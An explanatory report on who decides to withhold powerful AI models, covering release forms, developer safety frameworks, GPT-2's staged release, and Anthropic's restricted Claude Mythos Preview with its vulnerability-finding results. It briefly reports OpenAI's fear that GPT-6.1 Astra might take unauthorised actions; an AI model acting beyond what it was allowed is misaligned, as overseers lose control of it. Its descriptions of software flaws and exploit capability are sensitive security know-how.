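# Who decides that an AI model is too dangerous to release? Developer self-restraint as a precedent

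## Withholding an AI model: what is decided and who decides

When a company finishes training an AI model, it must decide who may use it, in what form, with what protections and from when. Usually the company offers the model to any customer who wants it. Occasionally its staff test the model, find that it could do serious harm, and keep it from general release. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic's own staff built the model, interpreted the test results and concluded that the public should not have it. The law did not require the company to seek anyone's approval, whether it chose to withhold the model or release it.

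Withholding a model in this way is rarely permanent. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic planned to open models of this class to everyone once it had tried out the necessary protections on a less dangerous one. As a result, sources use different terms for the decision. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release the model, while the Associated Press story that ran as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the same step a delay. The feared harm also varies. The concern with Mythos Preview was what users might do with it, whereas OpenAI worried that GPT-6.1 Astra itself might take steps nobody had authorised, because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks.

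### The forms a release can take

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Disputes since then have involved five forms of withholding.

Under the most closed form of access, the developer uses the model only inside the company, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Internal use still carries risk, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. The next most closed form is vetted access, where the developer or a government approves particular organisations or people. In a staged release, the developer releases smaller or weaker versions first, or widens access over time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues that starting with a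 small group leaves time to look for problems, and that a flaw found early does less damage than the same flaw in a stronger version that everyone already has. Nobody has fixed how long a stage should last. Solaiman estimated that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

General release makes the model available to any customer, usually with safeguards against misuse (refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks). Customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model itself. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it up, and run it on their own machines.

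Where a model runs determines what its developer can undo. On its own servers, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes its appeal as the power to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer loses these controls, and users can remove the content filters. Limiting the download to approved people is a weak substitute because files spread. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after that release.

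A developer cannot reverse the release of open weights, but it can reverse the other forms of release. Even then, it can only withdraw access. It can ban a hacker's account, but it cannot take away the hacker's knowledge of software flaws already found with the model's help. This is a reason to start with narrow access and widen it later. Narrow access reduces some risks but concentrates power in the few companies that hold the models, a trade-off that Solaiman put at the centre of the subject. *MAIAM* adds that the published schemes for release, including Solaiman's and Shevlane's, all describe choices that a developer makes about its own product.

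### The rules developers write for themselves

Since 2023, most leading developers have made these choices under a safety framework, published rules that link what a model can do to the protections it must have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* traces the idea to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's.

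Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI. In hacking, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development. Both thresholds are demanding because the framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind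 (2025) uses similar "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added a further tier of "tracked" levels.

Under OpenAI's rules, people within the company decide whether to release a model. Staff run automated tests and compile a report on the model's abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, which may rely on the model's resistance to jailbreaks (tricks to get help that the safeguards should block), on monitoring that catches abusers in time, or on admitting only trustworthy users. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The chief executive or that delegate also appoints the group's members and may decide without them. As a check, the board of directors can reverse a decision. OpenAI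 (2025) told governments before that year's AI summit in Paris that a board committee can delay a major release until the committee is satisfied.

Anthropic has a similar structure. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions about risk and any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway.

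The thresholds do not cover everything a developer might worry about. Anthropic's July 2026 version lists four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for AI that automates large-scale research. None covers hacking, the ability that led the company to restrict Mythos Preview. A developer can therefore withhold a model even when its thresholds do not require it to. Anthropic (2026) made this explicit in an April revision, stating that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, whether or not the policy requires it.

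Outsiders check some of this work, mostly by invitation. OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing when the company judges that a release warrants it and good testers are available. In November 2026 the company went further and let four outside groups begin work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were good. Anthropic must obtain an outside opinion on the substance of a risk report if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

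The companies themselves change the rules, and they do so often. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The biggest change came in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping its own models' risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to taking the industry-wide measures alone. A revision in April 2026 instead tightened oversight by giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's management proposed each change and its board approved it. OpenAI can likewise amend its own framework.

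### How a voluntary decision becomes a precedent

One act of restraint by a developer can become a precedent, a past decision that others copy, cite or have to answer to, whether or not any law requires it. This is true even if the developer can rewrite its own rules, and it happens in at least four ways.

When one developer withholds a model, its rivals may follow. Within days of Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview, Slashdot's *OpenAI To Limit New Model Release On Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI would restrict one of its own models, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) noted that OpenAI was keeping GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public. The timing does not prove copying, as OpenAI may already have had the plan. Anthropic does try to encourage such copying, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's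 chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account and it names no example, but the spread of safety frameworks from one company to a dozen is consistent with it.

When one developer withholds a model, the public, or at least the press, comes to expect the same of others. The Decoder ended its article on Mythos Preview by arguing that if OpenAI's next large model was similarly good at hacking, the way OpenAI released it would show whether Anthropic had set an industry norm or remained an exception. One article is weak evidence of public opinion, but it does show how one company's decision becomes a standard for judging another company that never agreed to it.

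Courts can treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but custom does not settle the question. The standard American example is the *T.J. Hooper*, a tug that lost its coal barge in a gale in 1928 because it had no working radio to receive the storm warning. The trial judge found that tugs almost universally carried such radios and held the owner liable. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand doubted that the custom existed but upheld the result because a whole industry can take less care than it should. Someone harmed with the help of a freely available hacking model could point to developers who withheld theirs. The defendant could reply that most of the industry releases its models with safeguards.

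Legislators can write the practice into law. GovAI regards the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. It addresses catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers still choose their own thresholds. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the statute requires companies to report on their protections but never requires them to halt a release.

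Developers' more ambitious promises may also lie outside what California can enforce, because developers keep them apart from their legal compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with legal requirements, and kept the practices that go beyond those requirements in its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

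### The main cases, 2019 to December 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, and releases it that November.
- May 2022: Google presents Imagen, an image generator, and keeps it closed to outsiders.
- June 2023: Meta presents Voicebox, a speech generator, and withholds the model and its code because of possible misuse.
- March 2024: OpenAI previews Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording, and limits it to a small group of partners.
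- April 2026: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations for defensive security work.
- April 2026: OpenAI keeps GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public.
- April 2026: GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biological research, is another with restricted access, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).
- June 2026: Anthropic pulls its Fable model after a US export-control order; OpenAI soon confines GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the administration's request, as the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* recounts.
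- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announces, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI rates Astra as its first Critical model and sets out stronger safeguards for its release, in *Path to Astra*.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

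People who follow these cases disagree about who should decide. Some would leave the decision to the developer, which knows the model best and can act before any law is ready. Others want a public authority to decide, because the people a mistake would harm have no say in a company's choice. Still others think access should be broad, because restricting a model gives a great deal of power to the few who have it and keeps useful tools from everyone else, including people who defend against attacks.

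## GPT-2 in 2019: the first model held back

GPT-2 is the oldest of these cases and one of the easiest to examine, because OpenAI eventually released the whole model. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 as a model that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It was trained on 8 million web pages collected from links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the company's previous model.

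GPT-2 wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article from a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes, an example the think tank CNAS highlighted in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). But GPT-2 was also unreliable. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did poorly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of texts, gave more control. OpenAI used it to make GPT-2 write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

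OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news stories, spam and fake posts on social media. It therefore published only the smallest version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text, and withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what such models might do.

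OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 broke with the custom among machine-learning researchers of publishing models so that others could check and extend them. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, draws on interviews with AI researchers to reconstruct how the company reached that decision. Staff had been trying out the model during 2018 and had begun to worry about "deep fakes for text". Some urged colleagues not to release it before that November's US midterm elections. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that holding the model back also had a "symbolic" purpose, because if researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while the stakes were low, they would not be ready when the stakes were high. OpenAI's staff also wanted to frame the subject before Google did, as a Google blog post in January 2019 had listed realistic long articles as an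 exciting use of a related technique.

### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced that it would release the model in stages, and by November it had published all four sizes.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (first reported as 117 million) | Technical paper and code for generating text |
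| May | 355 million (first reported as 345 million) | Sample output from all four sizes and part of the training data |
| 20 August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models, and a report on the release so far |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

From May onwards, OpenAI also considered whether others could replicate a model when deciding whether to release it. The company thought the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one, but released it partly because many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each version, how much human help this took, and how much demand there was for good uses.

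Between releases, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models. OpenAI approved each project, and a contract barred the researchers from sharing the models or using them for anything else. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after the models were fine-tuned.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed the model's output. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's ability. In August OpenAI said that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models. The Cornell team then compared different sizes of the model. Readers gave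 the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI saw a reason to release the full model, since it was barely more convincing than the version already public. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if a developer always compares the next model with the last one released, small increases can add up to a large one. Here the larger increase in credibility had come between the 355-million and 774-million versions.

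Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and generated synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but it was not evidence that any had tried.

Machine-written text proved hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. High accuracy matters because people still write most of the text online. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written, and a detector correctly judges 95% of both human and machine-written posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI concluded that detectors had to be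 combined with human judgment and data about where a text came from. It published its detector anyway, knowing that this would also help people evade it.

When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. The company added that it could not know of every threat. This caveat matters because anyone who had downloaded one of the smaller models could run it without OpenAI knowing.

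### The replications

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. What they did with their models varied a good deal.

The first prominent one was Grover, which a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built in about two months and presented in late May. It was designed to write fake news, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team kept its largest versions off the internet but sent them to researchers who asked by email. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, vetted applicants lightly, by looking up their names on Google. He told Shevlane that the greater danger was keeping such models from the people who might build defences.

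In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and planned to publish it. The project had taken about 200 hours and some $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy to explain how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, then conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that the field needed practice at holding back before it built something worse. Leahy changed course at once and kept the model private. For a few days in June, OpenAI's effort to keep the full model from the public had depended on persuading a student it had never heard of. Leahy's model later proved much weaker than GPT-2, so its release would have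 mattered little in practice.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August. It scored slightly below the full GPT-2 on standard tests but above the 774-million-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 and noted that the two students had no previous experience with language models. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if copying was difficult, and that models of this kind were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have made the copy for under $10,000. In 2023 people were still downloading the students' substitute for OpenAI's unreleased dataset close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by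 Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, whose users could specify the style of the output, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Sceptics had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, and CTRL partly removed that obstacle. The Grover team published its largest model the same month, on the grounds that similar ones were already available.

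Companies that sell computing power had their own reasons to help others train such models. Google supplied hardware for Grover, Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted to show how easily its chips could train these models. Its rival NVIDIA trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters. NVIDIA withheld the model but published code that made it far easier for anyone with enough NVIDIA chips to train one.

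Other developers went along with OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, said it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same out of respect for its colleagues, though it thought they exaggerated the risk. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could download something comparable to the full model. OpenAI finished its schedule in November, although larger models were already public, saying it wanted to give others a complete test case. A senior member of the company admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

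### Rehearsal or publicity stunt

The dispute began within hours of the announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl called the affair a triple win for OpenAI: it had good work to show, an inflated impression of its power and a chance to talk about saving the world. Journalists had also been able to try the model before other scientists, which added to the hostility. In August, VentureBeat repeated the charge of a publicity stunt and noted that OpenAI had changed its non-profit status in March and had since raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

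Any developer in OpenAI's position would have faced some of this suspicion. As Shevlane observes, a laboratory that wants to hold back a model has to argue that the model can do something new, and other researchers hear that as a claim to scientific credit. They had some grounds for objecting, since GPT-2's methods were conventional and it improved only slightly on earlier models on some standard measures, but its long passages of coherent text were new.

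OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could continue safely only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that specialists in AI policy had mostly welcomed the decision, even those who did not think this model very risky. They valued the attempt to start a norm.

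MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) interviewed Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, in August. Huyen doubted that the staged release had achieved much for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might help because it "sets a precedent for future projects". Clark made a similar argument, saying that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle dangerous research and had none, so OpenAI was making one.

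This means that rehearsal and publicity were less opposed than they seemed at the time. A rehearsal meant to change other people's habits needs an audience, and OpenAI's own staff admitted that the decision was symbolic. The publicity therefore does not prove that the fear was insincere. But because OpenAI had reasons to hold back even a fairly harmless model, the decision was a poor measure of how dangerous the company thought GPT-2 was.

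The debate produced no agreed rule. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing, but the guests could not agree. OpenAI set out its own recommendations in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), whose lead author was Irene Solaiman. OpenAI had picked all four of its partners itself. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), researchers at Stanford suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access to a model. Outside testers might otherwise keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear that the developer would cut them off.

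### From withholding to safeguards

For about a year, some large companies followed OpenAI's example and withheld models. In early 2020, Google kept back a chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not release a 17-billion-parameter language model. Shevlane found that they did this quietly, and attributes the withholding to internal reviews and fear of bad press.

The more lasting change came with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and admitted users gradually. GPT-3 also cost at least ten times as much to train as GPT-2, too much for students with free credits to replicate it. Instead of either publishing a model or withholding it, a developer could now add safeguards and then sell access. This became the usual practice, and companies later wrote it into their safety frameworks. Withholding a model became the exception, which is one reason Anthropic's decision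 about Mythos Preview attracted so much notice seven years after GPT-2.

It is much harder to say whether the caution over GPT-2 prevented any harm. The lack of known misuse by November 2019 could mean that the delay worked or that there was little to prevent. The timing suggests there was little to prevent, because a comparable model had been freely available since August and the detectors meant to protect readers were still not good enough to use alone. But a few months is a short time to look for covert propaganda, and OpenAI could not see what people did on their own machines. Even a firm finding that GPT-2 was harmless would be weak evidence about the risks of a model that can break into computers.

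Clark, by then at Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in 2024. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose everything by misjudging when. Clark saw a serious problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and warned that governments seldom give back the powers they gain this way. By 2024, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Clark still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do.

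## The case for letting the developer decide

Claude Mythos Preview is the best example for people who would trust developers with release decisions. When Anthropic restricted the model on 7 April 2026, it could name flaws in real software, and outsiders could check some of them. OpenAI could only describe how people might misuse GPT-2's text when it held that model back.

### What Anthropic's testers found

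Anthropic's security researchers published their evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Their method was simple. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy threw out the trivial findings. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and its skill at hacking came with general improvements in programming and reasoning.

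Three of the flaws had gone unnoticed for at least 16 years. The oldest, at 27 years, was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where each reported range ended but not where it began. An attacker could report a start so far away that the arithmetic overflowed and one number counted as both before the gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

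The 16-year-old flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into an attack. The 17-year-old flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, was much worse, because anyone on the internet could use it to take complete control of a server that used a common file-sharing protocol. FreeBSD copied up to 400 bytes of a stranger's message into a 96-byte space, and the usual protections against this mistake did not apply there. The model found the flaw and wrote a working attack within hours, with no human help after the first request. The attack code was too long for one message, so the model split it across six.

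The researchers also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. They gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites, and asked it to turn them into exploits, or working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's full report on its tests of the model, explains that the test consists of 250 attempts and that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. The total of 181 is therefore a poor measure of how many different ways in the model had found. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the browser. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

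In another comparison, each model tried about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. At the top step, the attacker controls what the program does next. Mythos Preview reached that step in ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher.

The most worrying result for a decision about general release may be a less formal one. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. After several thousand scans of Linux, however, the model could turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control but could not break in from outside.

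### What outsiders confirmed

Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of their findings because software maintainers had fixed less than 1% of them. For some of the rest, they published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will later let Anthropic prove it held a given document in April. Readers can't judge a document's quality from its hash, so they initially had to take Anthropic's word for most of the evidence.

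The three old flaws were real. Maintainers fixed the ones in OpenBSD and FFmpeg before the announcement, and the FreeBSD flaw has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The Firefox exploits and the ten takeovers remain Anthropic's own results, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran different tests and also found a large improvement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether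 the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos completed both of AISI's attack simulations.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave the strongest support of any user of the model. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, 180 of them of high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An attacker usually has to combine several high-severity flaws to break into Firefox. The model's advantage was in speed and volume. Mozilla said in a post, quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, that it had not seen any bug that an elite human researcher could not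 have found.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, were much less impressed. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, reports that Mythos Preview flagged five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier AI tools and called the excitement mainly marketing. But those earlier tools had already led to two to three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so there was less left to find. The result is good evidence that careful maintainers can protect themselves with tools anyone can buy, but weaker evidence about the many projects that had never done such a scan.

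### A restriction that Anthropic's rules did not require

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Staff had assessed the model under that policy, which has no threshold for hacking, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a primary reason for the limited release was the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

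This supports developer discretion. People write rules for the dangers they foresee, and staff who work with a model every day can respond to dangers the rules left out. But it also means different managers could have sold the same model to everyone without breaking the company's own rules.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic still gave some organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: three large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three makers of devices or chips (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), three sellers of networking or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations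 that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

The partners could use the model only for security work. Anthropic monitored their requests but did not block any, because a defender often has to do what an attacker does, such as writing an exploit to see whether a flaw matters. For a general release, it planned to block clearly malicious requests, such as those for computer worms, and most requests for exploits. It intended to test these safeguards first on a new Opus model, which was less capable, so a failure would be less dangerous. Security professionals hindered by the safeguards could apply for an exemption.

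In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and admitted that it did not yet have adequate safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, far more than it could vet one by one.

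Anthropic later released a more capable model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in hacking and biology. Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals could apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels. So the April restriction led to wider access, as Anthropic had said it would.

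### Knowledge, speed and the lack of an alternative

A developer learns what its model can do before anyone else. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard about it. Only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so outsiders, including any regulator relying on published results, would have had little reason to expect such a jump in the new model's ability to exploit flaws.

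Early knowledge is useful only if the company looks hard for dangers and acts on what it finds, even when that reduces its sales. Anthropic did both here, but it admitted in the system card that it had found oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company also failed to publish an analysis of the model's risks when its own policy required one. A company that understands its model well may still know little about the water companies and hospitals that attackers would use it against.

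A developer can also act quickly. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Partners had been working with the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement. No legislature could have written a rule in that time. Speed matters more for getting a model to defenders and shutting off access when something goes wrong than for withholding it, since a developer that is unsure can just wait. But a company can release a model as quickly as it can restrict one, so the value of speed depends on whether its managers will slow down when a competitor is about to launch.

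Another argument for letting Anthropic decide is that no law in April 2026 gave a public authority the job of approving Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had refused to decide because it had no mandate, it would still have had to sell the model, share it or shelve it. This seems to me the hardest argument to answer about April 2026, and it requires little of the company beyond good faith while no authority has that job. But it gives no reason to let the company keep deciding once a competent authority exists, and it does not answer the objection that a private company has no legitimate claim to decide for everyone. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing.

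### Did defenders get a head start?

The most practical argument for vetted access is that it gives defenders time. If they can use a powerful model before attackers have anything similar, they can find flaws first and fix them. But a maintainer still has to write a patch, and users have to install it. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, and Carlini and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could turn a known Linux flaw into a complete attack in under a day for less than $2,000.

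Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, archived the numbers of reports and patches as of 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the count as of 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
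| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May it was too early to judge, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained. By November the 90-day window no longer explained the missing fixes. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about three in five of those early reports would still have had no known fix after more than five months. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the reports already sent.

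The true position is probably somewhat better than this. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some reports describe bugs that are false, trivial or already known. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some totals in November after finding many duplicates. Security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without such a review.

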